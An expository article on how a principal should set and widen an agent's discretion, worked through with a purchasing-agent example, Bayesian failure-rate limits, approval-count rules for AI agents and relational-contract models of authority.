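# Widening an agent's discretion as it builds a track record

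## Discretion, bias and what repetition adds

In economics, delegation means that one party, the principal, lets another, the agent, make decisions whose results the principal bears. The agent can be a person, a firm or an AI system. Principals seldom hand over every decision at once. A bank, for example, may let a new loan officer approve small loans alone, then raise the limit after a few good years or lower it after a run of defaults. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied how much freedom a principal should grant in a single interaction. Later work studies how that freedom should change as the agent builds a track record, the observed history of its decisions and their outcomes.

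### A firm and its purchasing agent

Suppose a firm, the principal, lets a software agent buy its supplies. The agent may place any single order up to a limit without approval, and a manager reviews the limit each month. The agent's discretion, or authority, is the set of actions it may take without approval. With a limit of $900, that set is every order of $900 or less.

An agent's discretion can be wider than its formal limit suggests. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A manager who approves every larger order without reading it keeps formal authority over those orders but gives the agent real authority.

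The firm delegates because the agent has information that the manager lacks. It tracks stock, delivery times and bookings, and can work out how large an order the firm needs. But suppose its developers built it above all to avoid running out of stock, so it always prefers to order $100 more than the firm would want. This gap between the agent's preferred choice and the principal's is the agent's bias. The manager may not know how large it is. An agent's type is a lasting trait that the principal cannot see, such as competence, honesty or (here) the size of the bias.

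The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received a period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff next month is worth nine tenths of the same payoff this month, and at δ = 0 it is worth nothing. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself to a future rule even when she will later prefer to break it. The firm needs some commitment even within one month. When an order for $600 comes in, a manager who knows about the $100 bias can infer that $500 was right and will want to trim the order. An agent that anticipates the trimming will pad its orders further, so the limit only works if the manager doesn't change orders below it.

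### The best limit for a single dealing

The economist Bengt Holmström posed the one-shot problem in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates his benchmark model. The state s, here the order size the firm needs, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 represents $1,000. Only the agent sees s. If the agent takes action a, the firm loses (a − s)² and the agent loses (a − s − b)², so the firm's ideal order is s and the agent's is s + b, where b is the bias. The firm cannot use money to steer the agent. It can only choose which actions to permit, and the agent cannot request an exception.

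Suppose the firm sets a cap c. The agent orders s + b as long as that is below c, and orders c otherwise, so the cap binds whenever s is above c − b. The firm's expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term covers the states where the cap does not bind, and the firm loses b² in each of them. The other two terms come from integrating (c − s)² over the states where the cap binds. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is negative below c = 1 − b and positive above it. The loss is therefore smallest when the cap is 1 − b, for any bias up to one half.

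A cap of 1 − b binds for states between 1 − 2b and 1. The agent places the same order in all of them, so the firm wants that order to equal the average need across them, which is the midpoint, 1 − b.

Substituting the cap into L gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³. For the purchasing agent, with b = 0.1, the best limit is $900 and the expected loss is about 0.0087. Unlimited discretion gives an expected loss of 0.01, because every order is $100 too large. If the firm ignores the agent and always orders $500, the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. In dollars, the typical miss (the square root of the expected loss) is about $93 with the cap, $100 without it and $289 with the fixed order.

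| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with fixed order of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, nearly all of the gain comes from letting the agent act at all, and the cap adds little. At a bias of 0.3 the cap matters much more, because full discretion is worse than ignoring the agent, while capped discretion is better than either. At 0.5 the best cap falls to the fixed order, and at that bias or higher the firm gains nothing from the agent's information.

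This calculation finds the best cap, but another kind of rule might do better. Forbidding a band of middling orders, for instance, makes the firm worse off when the state is uniform. An agent whose preferred order falls inside the band moves to the nearer edge, up about as often as down, so the average overspend stays at b and the firm takes on extra variance. Anesi and Seidmann credit Melumad and Shibano with the proof that the interval from b to 1 − b is the optimal set. Its lower limit has no effect, since this agent never wants to order less than b. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a cap of 0.8 for a bias of 0.1, but on an action scale shifted down by b, so the rule is the same.

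The uniform distribution matters a good deal, because without it a cap may not be the best rule. In Jia's counterexample, converted to the firm's scale, the firm needs either $400 or $900 of supplies, with equal probability, and the agent would order $500 or $1,000 respectively. If the agent may choose only $400 or $900, it picks the figure nearer its own preference, and the firm gets exactly what it wants. The best cap, $900, still lets the agent spend $500 when the firm needs only $400, for an expected loss of 0.005. Outside the benchmark, more bias also need not mean less discretion. In Holmström's model a less biased agent always gets a wider set of actions, but Anesi and Seidmann show that when the state can take only a few values, a slight rise in bias usually shifts all the permitted actions upward without removing any.

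A cap is still optimal in a setting much closer to real purchasing. Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, study an organisation whose purchasing division knows how valuable a good is but spends too freely. The division must bargain with a supplier whose costs are known only to the supplier. Under a standard condition on the distribution of values, the organisation should give the division full flexibility below a cap on expected spending. Both want any given quantity bought as cheaply as possible and disagree only about how much to buy, so the organisation gains nothing by interfering in the bargaining. If high-cost suppliers are common enough, a simple schedule with a maximum price for each quantity achieves the same result.

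Two papers from 2026 extend the one-shot theory by dropping the assumption that the principal knows how likely each state is. Jia assumes that she knows only the average state, and finds that she should draw the cap at random. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that she doesn't know even the average and judges a rule by its worst case. A fixed cap then gives her no better guarantee than full discretion, and the best rule combines a default action with a separate, higher range whose endpoints are random.

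### What a single dealing leaves out

In these models, the agent's bias and the distribution of needs can both change the limit. In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025), the principal also grants more discretion when the agent has better outside options. The agent's past conduct does not affect the limit, because the models cover a single dealing in which the agent has no record.

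One-shot models can partly handle an agent whose bias is unknown. In *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, Tanner (2018) finds that a principal with sufficiently concave utility (roughly, one who minds large errors much more than small ones) should impose the same cap on every agent. If her utility is less concave, she should offer a choice of terms, so that agents with different biases choose different ones. In both cases, she sets the terms before she has seen the agent do anything.

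Suppose the firm in the purchasing example must set a single cap without knowing whether the agent's bias is 0 or 0.2, and puts probability p on 0.2. Averaging the earlier derivative over the two cases gives a best cap of 1 − 0.2√p. At even odds the limit should be about $859. It should rise to about $937 if the firm becomes 90 per cent sure that the agent is unbiased, and fall to about $810 if the firm becomes 90 per cent sure of the larger bias, but neither change can happen in a one-shot model because p is fixed.

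In the firm's actual arrangement, another month follows, and this changes two things. First, the manager can revise p after seeing what the agent bought and what became of it. If she could see afterwards exactly what each order should have been, a single order below the limit would remove her uncertainty about the agent. Usually she sees only rough signs, such as leftover stock or a rushed reorder, so the revision takes time. Second, the firm gains leverage because it sets the agent's future limit, which gives an agent that prefers a higher limit a reason to care how this month's orders will look.

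### Learning and reward

Each of those changes gives the firm a reason to let the limit depend on the record. A principal acting on the learning motive widens or narrows discretion because the record has changed its estimate of the agent. A principal acting on the reward motive promises wider or narrower discretion later to influence what the agent does now. The two motives can look identical from outside, since under both the limit goes up after good months and down after bad ones. Two extreme cases show how they differ.

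First, suppose the firm knows everything about the agent that matters, including that its bias is exactly 0.1. The firm then learns nothing from a good or bad month, and the best limit for any month taken alone is $900, whatever happened before. If the firm still ties the limit to the record, it can only be to influence the agent through reward. In the model, lifting the $900 limit for one month is worth about 0.0027 to the agent, because it can then place larger orders. If that month is the next one and δ = 0.9, the promise is worth about 0.0024 to the agent today. Lifting the limit also raises the firm's loss by about 0.0013, so when next month arrives the firm would prefer to keep it. The promise therefore needs either commitment or a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they value the future relationship. Li, Matouschek and Powell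 (2017) analyse authority promised under relational contracts in *Power dynamics in organizations*.

Now suppose instead that the firm does not know the agent's bias, and that the agent ignores the future (δ = 0). No promise or threat about next month's limit can affect what the agent orders today. The agent's record is still informative, because an agent with a bias of 0.2 leaves more surplus stock than an unbiased one. The firm should adjust the limit as its estimate of the bias changes, and learning is its only reason to do so. It does not need to commit to future limits, since each month it sets the limit that looks best on current evidence.

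The two motives can therefore lead to different decisions. Say a warehouse flood ruins a month's purchases, and everyone agrees that the agent had nothing to do with it. A firm that is only learning from the record leaves the limit alone, but a firm that uses the limit as a reward might have to cut it, if its announced rule was based on monthly losses and it wants its announcements believed. A manager who is only learning can also keep her rule secret, whereas a reward can't change the agent's behaviour unless the agent can anticipate it.

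Political scientists draw the same distinction in elections. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argues that voters who turn an incumbent out might be selecting good types or sanctioning poor performance. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, include both in a two-period model. A politician in the second and last period faces no further election, so she makes the least effort possible, whatever her type or history. The voter therefore considers only what the first period revealed about the incumbent's quality, which in the terms used here is the learning motive alone. Yet the incumbent works harder in the first period, because better results make her look better. A principal who means only to learn can thus also create incentives, if the agent cares about the future and understands how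 the principal will interpret the record.

Stronger incentives can also reduce learning. Ashworth and colleagues show that this happens when effort and quality are substitutes, meaning that extra effort improves a weak politician's results more than a strong one's. Suppose that extra price checks help a poorly designed purchasing agent a lot and a well designed one hardly at all. A scheme that induces more checking improves this month's purchases, but it also brings the two agents' results closer together, so the manager learns less from the record about which kind of agent she has.

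## A track record as evidence about the agent

Suppose the purchasing agent does not respond to incentives, so learning is the manager's only reason to adjust its limit. The agent fails on a fixed fraction of its purchases, say by paying a seller who never delivers, and the manager does not know the fraction. This assumes that the agent does not pick its risks to make its record look good, and that the provider does not replace the model halfway through.

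### Setting the limit from the failure rate

Assume that a failed purchase loses its whole amount. If the firm tolerates a fixed expected loss per transaction, then

limit = tolerated expected loss per transaction ÷ estimated failure rate.

With a tolerated loss of $5 and an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100, the limit is $500, because a $500 order that fails one time in a hundred loses $5 on average.

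The manager needs a starting belief about the failure rate and a way to revise it. A common choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works like a tally of a failures and b successes. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each new failure adds one to a, and each successful purchase adds one to b. A manager who starts from Beta(1, 99) behaves as if she had already watched 100 purchases and seen one fail.

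| Record so far | Belief | Estimated failure rate | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Beta(1, 99) | 1.00% | $500 |
| 300 clean purchases | Beta(1, 399) | 0.25% | $2,000 |
| Then one failure | Beta(2, 399) | 0.50% | about $1,000 |
| Then 399 more clean purchases | Beta(2, 798) | 0.25% | $2,000 |

Before the failure, each clean purchase adds $5 to the limit. Afterwards, each adds only $2.50, so the agent needs 399 more clean purchases to get back to $2,000. The sudden cut and the slow recovery come entirely from how the estimate is calculated, with no punishment added.

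When two records have the same estimated failure rate, a new failure lowers the limit less for the longer one. Suppose a second agent has 4 failures in 1,900 purchases. Its tally is 5 failures in 2,000, so it also has an estimated rate of 0.25 per cent and a limit of $2,000. One more failure cuts its limit to about $1,670, compared with $1,000 for the first agent. The estimate is an average over the whole tally, so one new purchase changes it less among 2,000 than among 400. But the first failure in a clean record halves the limit however long the record is, because a, the number of failures in the tally, goes from 1 to 2.

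The starting belief matters a lot at first and less later. A manager who began with Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally likely, would start the agent with a $10 limit. After 300 clean purchases she would allow $1,510, about a quarter less than her colleague would.

### The average and the bound

For the expected loss on the next purchase, the average failure rate is all the manager needs. But she may also want assurance that the true rate is below some figure, perhaps because the firm could not survive a bad surprise. If the true rate is p and purchases are independent, the chance of n clean purchases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out rates of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, she needs n large enough to push this chance down to 0.05:

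n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean purchases needed | Time at ten orders per working day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | six weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | over a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | twelve years |

After 300 clean purchases, the average is 0.25 per cent but the bound is still about 1 per cent. A firm that used the bound in the limit rule would still have a limit of about $500.

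Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this formula to AI agents. Both work at Pheo, which makes software that checks an agent's actions before they run. They argue against the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a different figure, about 8 per cent if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. To show a rate below 2 per cent, they require 149 clean runs in a row, and a single rejection by the human reviewer resets the count to zero. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 2 per cent would need 965 approvals on average to reach 149 in a row.

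Resetting the count after a failure erases that failure from the record. Any agent that keeps trying will eventually go 149 approvals without a failure. One with a true failure rate of 3 per cent does so after about 3,100 approvals on average, and the rule then promotes it. The 95 per cent confidence applies only to a single run whose length the firm fixed in advance, not to the first clean run among many attempts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports an older result by Littlewood and Wright. When engineers fix a fault after a failed test, it is more conservative to keep the whole history, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count. In one of the paper's examples, software that would have needed 4,602 clean demands (requests to do its job) needs 9,229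 demands in total after one failure.

A bound on single actions can also sound more reassuring than it is. Taneja and Weber point out that at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a related point about testing whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing each of five steps and every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs about ten billion attempts on average. An agent with the same record on single steps needs only about 500 if it keeps the steps it has passed.

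The outcomes in a track record may also not be independent. Purchases from the same supplier, or in the same week of odd prices, tend to go right or wrong together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this correlation and find that in some cases a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. This can happen because, if outcomes come in long streaks, a clean record may be one lucky streak that reveals little about the underlying failure rate, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against long streaks.

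### Using the worst defensible prior

A full prior such as Beta(1, 99) gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and a manager would struggle to defend most of those numbers. With conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety engineering, she states only the few beliefs she can support. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and she draws her conclusion from the one that makes the agent look worst.

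Say the manager can defend a single belief, that there is an 80 per cent chance the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower. She wants 95 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 100. The worst prior puts the whole 80 per cent at exactly 1 in 1,000, because a better agent would have been more likely to produce a clean record and so would have strengthened the case. It puts the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 100, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of passing for a good one. After n clean purchases, her confidence is at least

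0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95 per cent at 173 purchases. If she could justify only even odds that the agent is good, she would need 326. If she could not justify any odds, no record would be long enough, because the worst prior would then put all its probability above 1 in 100.

This caution can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor wants 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she commits only to the probabilities that this prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, she needs 46,861. After two failures, the totals rise to 13,855 and 75,760. With only two ranges, a single failure would leave her worst-case confidence at zero permanently. Salako and Muhammad defend this result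 on the grounds that an assessor whose evidence cannot exclude terrible software should not claim that it does.

Engineers who face such numbers usually make claims about a short period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. An aircraft type may eventually make 100 million flights or more, but its test programme might supply only a thousand. The certifier needs confidence only about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Six safe months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose the same approach for self-driving cars. Similarly, a firm that reviews its purchasing limit every month needs each limit to be right only for that month. The first period has the least evidence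 to support it, so somebody has to bear the risk before there is much of a record.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a developer who monitors near misses and corrects their causes gains confidence faster than losses accumulate, if near misses are much more common than losses. For a purchasing agent, a near miss might be a duplicate order that the supplier queried before shipping.

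### Delegating in order to learn

Only delegated decisions add to the record, so the principal has a reason to delegate slightly more than today's payoff alone would justify. Suppose an agent saves the firm $10 a month if it is good and costs it $12 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Delegating for one month loses $1 on average. A firm that considers only that month will keep the work with its manager and face the same odds next month. But if one month of delegation shows which kind of agent it has, the firm can keep a good one and drop a bad one. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, one further month with a good agent adds 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 = $4.50 to the expected value of delegating now.

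The limit rule suggests how the manager can get this information while risking little money. If the failure rate is the same for every size of order, she learns as much from a $20 purchase as from a $2,000 one, so she should gather her data on small orders. She has reason to go above today's best limit only if she can learn something from large orders that she can't learn from small ones.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat repeated delegation to AI as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best by playing them. In their preliminary simulations, a standard method that favours options whose value is still uncertain converges on the best delegation policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

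In that setting the principal learns from results alone. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) gives the agent private information and a bias. The agent divides its effort between a safe task with a known return and a risky project. If the project is good, successes arrive at random at an average rate λ. In the simplest version, a bad project never succeeds. Everyone sees the successes, but only the agent knows θ, its initial estimate of the chance that the project is good. The agent also gains more from success, relative to the safe task, than the principal does. Guo measures this with a benefit-cost ratio, η = (λh − s)/s, where h is the value of a success and s is the return on the safe task. As in Holmström's model, the principal can only restrict what the agent does.

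As time passes without a success, the probability p that the project is good drifts down. Acting alone, each party would give up when p reached

p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η),

where r is the discount rate, the continuous-time counterpart of δ. Take r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4 per month, with η equal to 1 for the principal and 2 for the agent. The principal would stop at a probability of 1/6 and the agent at 1/11. A principal who cared only about immediate returns would stop at 1/2, so everything she does between 1/2 and 1/6 is for the sake of information.

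Guo shows that, under a condition on how θ is distributed, the principal should use a cutoff, θ*. Agents that start with an estimate below θ* may stop when they like. All those above it must stop when an agent with estimate θ* would have chosen to. If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the cutoff in this example works out at 0.6. With no success, the project then runs for the following number of months:

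| Agent's initial estimate θ | Principal's ideal | Agent's ideal | Under the cutoff rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 6.8 |

Pessimistic agents therefore experiment for longer than the principal would like, and the most optimistic ones stop too soon. She accepts the early stopping because she can't tell a promising project from a mediocre one whose agent exaggerates.

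In practice the rule is a deadline. The principal announces that the project will end after 6.8 months unless it succeeds, and leaves the agent alone until then. In the simplest version, a single success proves that the project is good and removes the deadline. When successes are only suggestive, each one extends it, so the agent's discretion grows with its record. The principal doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance. If the agent gives up early, its estimate of the chance that the project is good has fallen to 1/11, well past the point at which she would have stopped. If it is still going at 6.8 months, its initial estimate must have been at least 0.6, and for the average agent in that group 6.8 months is exactly what she would choose. This result depends on the agent wanting to continue for longer than the principal would like. If it wanted to stop too early, the best rule would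 require commitment.

In Guo's model, the principal controls the experiment from start to finish. In McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022), the agent pays for the trial and can quit. His main example is a drug company that runs trials for a regulator and wants approval sooner than the regulator does. If the regulator ran the trials herself, she would approve the drug once the evidence crossed a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is no longer best when the company can quit. Suppose results have been poor and the company is about to give up. If the regulator keeps the threshold where it is, the trial ends and she gets nothing. She can instead lower it a little at that point, which doesn't affect anything that happened earlier, while keeping it high enough that approval would still be worthwhile. The trial then continues, and she has some chance of a useful drug.

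The optimal approval threshold starts out fixed, falls each time the evidence reaches a new low that would otherwise make the company quit, and never rises again. The regulator lowers it to keep the company in the trial, even though her opinion of the drug has just got worse. Below a certain level of evidence, she lets the company abandon the project. McClellan concludes that projects approved after a long trial are more often bad than those approved quickly. A long probation may therefore not be a sign of thorough vetting if the standard fell along the way.

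The pattern changes when the company has private information about the drug. The regulator may then offer a fast track to companies that say they are confident. These companies start with a lower threshold, but it jumps up if the evidence falls to a set level. A company that is only pretending to be confident has more reason to expect this jump, so the offer is less attractive to it.

### From small purchases to large ones

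The limit rule raises the ceiling to $2,000 after 300 clean purchases, which may all have been for printer paper. It relies on the failure rate being the same at every purchase size, and there are good reasons to doubt that. An agent with a slight preference for a particular supplier gains much more by indulging it on a $20,000 order than on a $20 one. Fraudsters and hard bargainers focus on large orders. Large orders also lead to different errors, because they are more likely to involve a negotiated contract or an unfamiliar product, and routine reorders don't test the agent on either.

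Even moderate doubt about whether the small-order record applies to large orders can more than halve the limit. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that large orders fail at the same rate as small ones, and otherwise regards the small-order record as irrelevant to them. Her estimate for large orders is then halfway between 0.25 per cent and 1 per cent, and the limit is $800 instead of $2,000. However many small orders the agent completes, her estimate for large orders cannot fall below 0.5 per cent, so the limit can never pass $1,000.

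Research on self-driving cars finds a similar ceiling. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that clean miles in one city count fully as evidence about another if the assessor is certain that the second is no more dangerous. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference to study an assessor who is only 90 per cent sure, for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, after which the gain levels off.

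That example is also favourable because summer was the easier setting, with 9 per cent of its scenarios adverse against 14 per cent in winter. A firm that raises a purchasing limit usually gives the agent harder decisions, and it would then be difficult to defend 90 per cent confidence that things are no worse. Herrmann and colleagues note more generally that an agent with wider reach meets a different mix of problems. An estimate from the old mix may not hold for the new one.

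A firm can respond by keeping separate tallies for different sizes of order, and by raising the limit in steps small enough that the top of the old range resembles the bottom of the new one. Taneja and Weber's software similarly keeps a separate count for each class of action on each resource. The drawback is that every count starts from zero. In their scheme, 13 of the 33 classes, including deleting a repository and changing access rights, always need approval, on the grounds that a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible.

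A higher limit usually also removes the human reviewer. Taneja and Weber note that if people approved every action in the record, the record partly measures the people. If an agent proposes a bad order 2 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of them, a firm that counts only the orders that went through will see a failure rate of about 0.2 per cent and set a limit of about $2,500. Without the reviewer, the correct limit is $250. The firm can close most of this gap by counting rejected orders as failures, but it will still leave out the errors that the reviewer missed unless they come to light later.

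## Authority as a reward for good decisions

A manager who already knows her agent's bias can still promise it more freedom later in return for good choices now. Michael Powell, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, remembers such a promise from a job at a burger chain, where he might one day have become a supervisor if he was nice to customers. He tells the story in *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017), a Kellogg Insight article about the model of authority under relational contracts that he built with Jin Li and Niko Matouschek.

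### The monthly choice

The model has a principal and an agent who deal with each other indefinitely. Suppose the principal is a firm that signs one supply contract a month. The agent has a favourite supplier, which is always available. There is also a default option, which is worth nothing to either side. In some months another supplier offers a bargain, which the firm would choose.

When the agent proposes a contract, the manager can tell whether it is a bargain or the agent's favourite, but she can't see which other contracts were available. If the agent proposes its favourite, there may have been no bargain that month, or the agent may have concealed one.

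Li and colleagues write B for what each side gets from its own preferred project and b for what it gets from the other side's. In this example, B = 10, b = 7, and the bargain is available with probability p = 0.6. The bargain is then worth 10 to the firm and 7 to the agent, while the favourite is worth 7 to the firm and 10 to the agent. Both sides know these numbers, including the bias.

The firm can't pay for good proposals, perhaps because it is short of cash or its rules limit bonuses. The manager has the final say every month and can't commit to what she will approve later. A contract yields nothing unless both sides put effort into carrying it out, so each can punish a broken promise by withholding effort.

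The optimal arrangement uses at most four regimes. The table shows what each is worth in an average month while it lasts.

| Regime | What the agent proposes | Firm's payoff | Agent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centralization | Always the default | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted empowerment | The bargain if there is one, otherwise the default | 6 | 4.2 |
| Cooperative empowerment | The bargain if there is one, otherwise its favourite | 8.8 | 8.2 |
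| Unrestricted empowerment | Always its favourite | 7 | 10 |

Under the last three regimes, the manager approves any proposal from the agent that the regime allows. She keeps formal authority throughout, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but the regimes differ in how much real authority the agent has.

Cooperative empowerment is the best of the four for the firm, but whenever a bargain is available, the agent can gain 3 by pretending that it isn't. Restricted empowerment removes this incentive, because the agent's only permitted alternative to the bargain is a default worth nothing to it. If the agent proposes its favourite anyway, the manager sees the breach at once. But under restriction the firm gets nothing in the 40 per cent of months without a bargain, so it would rather give the agent a free hand forever (7 a month) than restrict it forever (6 a month). Li and colleagues assume this ranking,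 b > pB, for their main results.

### What the firm owes the agent

To keep the agent honest under cooperative empowerment, the manager has to make its future depend on what it proposes. She can do this by keeping track of a single number, the agent's promised value u. This is the average payoff the agent can expect from now on, with later months discounted:

u = (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …),

where x₀ is this month's payoff, x₁ next month's, and so on. The factor 1 − δ scales the sum so that a payoff of 10 in every month gives u = 10. No promise can be higher than that, since 10 is the most the agent can get in any month.

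Write u_h for the promise the agent carries into next month if it proposes the bargain, and u_l for the promise if it proposes its favourite. Honesty requires that the bargain be worth at least as much to the agent as the favourite, once the future is included:

(1 − δ)b + δu_h ≥ (1 − δ)B + δu_l.

The manager must also deliver what she has already promised, so the two cases have to average out to u:

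u = p[(1 − δ)b + δu_h] + (1 − p)[(1 − δ)B + δu_l].

She gains nothing by making the gap between u_h and u_l larger than honesty requires. Her own expected payoff is a concave function of u, so widening the spread of promises around the same average can only lower it. She can therefore let the first condition hold exactly. The two square brackets are then equal, and since they average to u, each must equal u. Solving for next month's promise gives

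u_h = (u − (1 − δ)b)/δ after the bargain, and

u_l = (u − (1 − δ)B)/δ after the favourite.

The promise works like a debt. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the firm owes the agent 8.5. This month's contract reduces the debt, and the remainder grows by a factor of 1/0.9. A bargain reduces the debt by 0.7 to 7.8, which then grows to 8.67. The favourite reduces it by 1 to 7.5, which then grows to 8.33. An agent that proposes the bargain takes less now, so the firm owes it more authority later.

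### How authority settles

Li and colleagues prove that the principal's best relational contract begins with cooperative empowerment. The table shows two unbroken runs at δ = 0.9, starting from an illustrative promise of 8.5.

| Choices in a row | Promise if all are bargains | Promise if all are favourites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 8.67 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 8.85 | 8.15 |
| 3 | 9.06 | 7.94 |
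| 4 | 9.29 | 7.71 |
| 5 | 9.54 | 7.46 |
| 6 | 9.82 | 7.18 |
| 7 | – | 6.86 |

Cooperative empowerment works for promises between 7 and 9.7. At 9.7, one more bargain raises the promise to exactly 10. Above 9.7, the next bargain would require a promise higher than 10, which the manager can't keep. After six bargains in a row the promise is 9.82, so a lottery that both sides can observe gives the agent permanent full authority with a probability of about 41 per cent. Otherwise the promise goes back to 9.7, and if there is a bargain the next month, the agent is certain to get full authority.

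The lower cutoff is 7 because an agent under cooperative empowerment never gets less than 7 in a month. The firm can keep a promise below 7 only if some months end in the default. After seven favourites in a row, the promise is 6.86 and there is another lottery. This time the chance of permanent restriction is only about 5 per cent, and otherwise the promise returns to 7.

The agent will still be restricted eventually, after another 21 months on average. When the promise is at 7, a bargain reduces it by 0.7 and the remaining 6.3 grows back to exactly 7, so good choices no longer raise it. Each month without a bargain brings another lottery, with about a 12 per cent chance of restriction.

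These numbers satisfy the paper's conditions. The restriction is stable because an agent that defied it would gain 1 in present value and lose a future worth 4.2. Li and colleagues rule out centralization when B/b is less than (1 − δp)/(1 − δ). Here B/b is 1.43 and the threshold is 4.6, so centralization never occurs. An agent that loses its authority in this example still chooses the contract in six months out of ten, whereas Kellogg Insight's article describes the end point as either full autonomy or none.

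Unbroken runs are rare, so most agents move up and down for a while before they settle. They all settle eventually, because in the optimal contract cooperative empowerment ends after a finite but random number of periods, and the regime that follows is permanent. An agent that starts at 8.5 has about an 81 per cent chance of ending with full authority. In other repeated models, discretion tends to shrink as the relationship matures. One example is Lipnowski and Ramos's repeated game without commitment, which *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) lists among its forerunners.

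The order of good and bad months matters too. Three bargains followed by three favourites raise the promise from 8.5 to 8.71, while the reverse order lowers it to 8.29. The first agent has about a 93 per cent chance of ending with full authority and the second about 61 per cent, although both made each choice three times. Early choices count for more because the debt they create has longer to grow. A manager who was only learning, and used the Beta tally to estimate a fixed failure rate, would treat the two records as identical.

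### Honest agents that lose authority

Every agent in this equilibrium is honest and proposes the bargain whenever there is one. The manager knows this, so when an agent proposes its favourite, she can infer that no bargain was available. She lowers its promise anyway, because otherwise any agent could propose its favourite every month and claim that it had no choice.

When agents start at 8.5, about 19 per cent end up permanently restricted even though they never broke the understanding. They were unlucky in which suppliers turned up, especially in the early months. A manager acting on the learning motive would have no reason to restrict any of them.

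In any single month, however, the unlucky agent loses nothing overall. It gets 10 from its favourite instead of 7 from the bargain, and a lower promise of future value exactly cancels the difference, so its total value is u whether or not it finds a bargain. But without a bargain it receives more of that value early, and enough early benefits can use up the promise that would have kept it in authority.

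Restriction hurts the firm as well. The bargain and the favourite each produce a combined payoff of 17, so moving from cooperation to full authority only shifts value from the firm to the agent. Permanent restriction reduces the combined payoff by 6.8 a month on average, because the agent must choose the default whenever no bargain is available. If the manager could see which contracts were available, she could forgive honest agents and still catch dishonest ones. Cooperation would then last indefinitely, and the firm would earn 8.8 a month.

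A manager who can choose the opening promise faces a tradeoff. A lower start leaves more for the firm at first, but it makes wasteful restriction likely to happen more often and sooner. The best start for the firm in this example is about 8.1, lower than the 8.5 in the table. The relationship is then worth about 8.6 to the firm, close to the 8.8 it would get with perfect sight. But about three in five agents now end up permanently restricted, all of them honest. A scheme can therefore be very good for the firm on average and still treat most of its agents in a way that looks unjust from outside.

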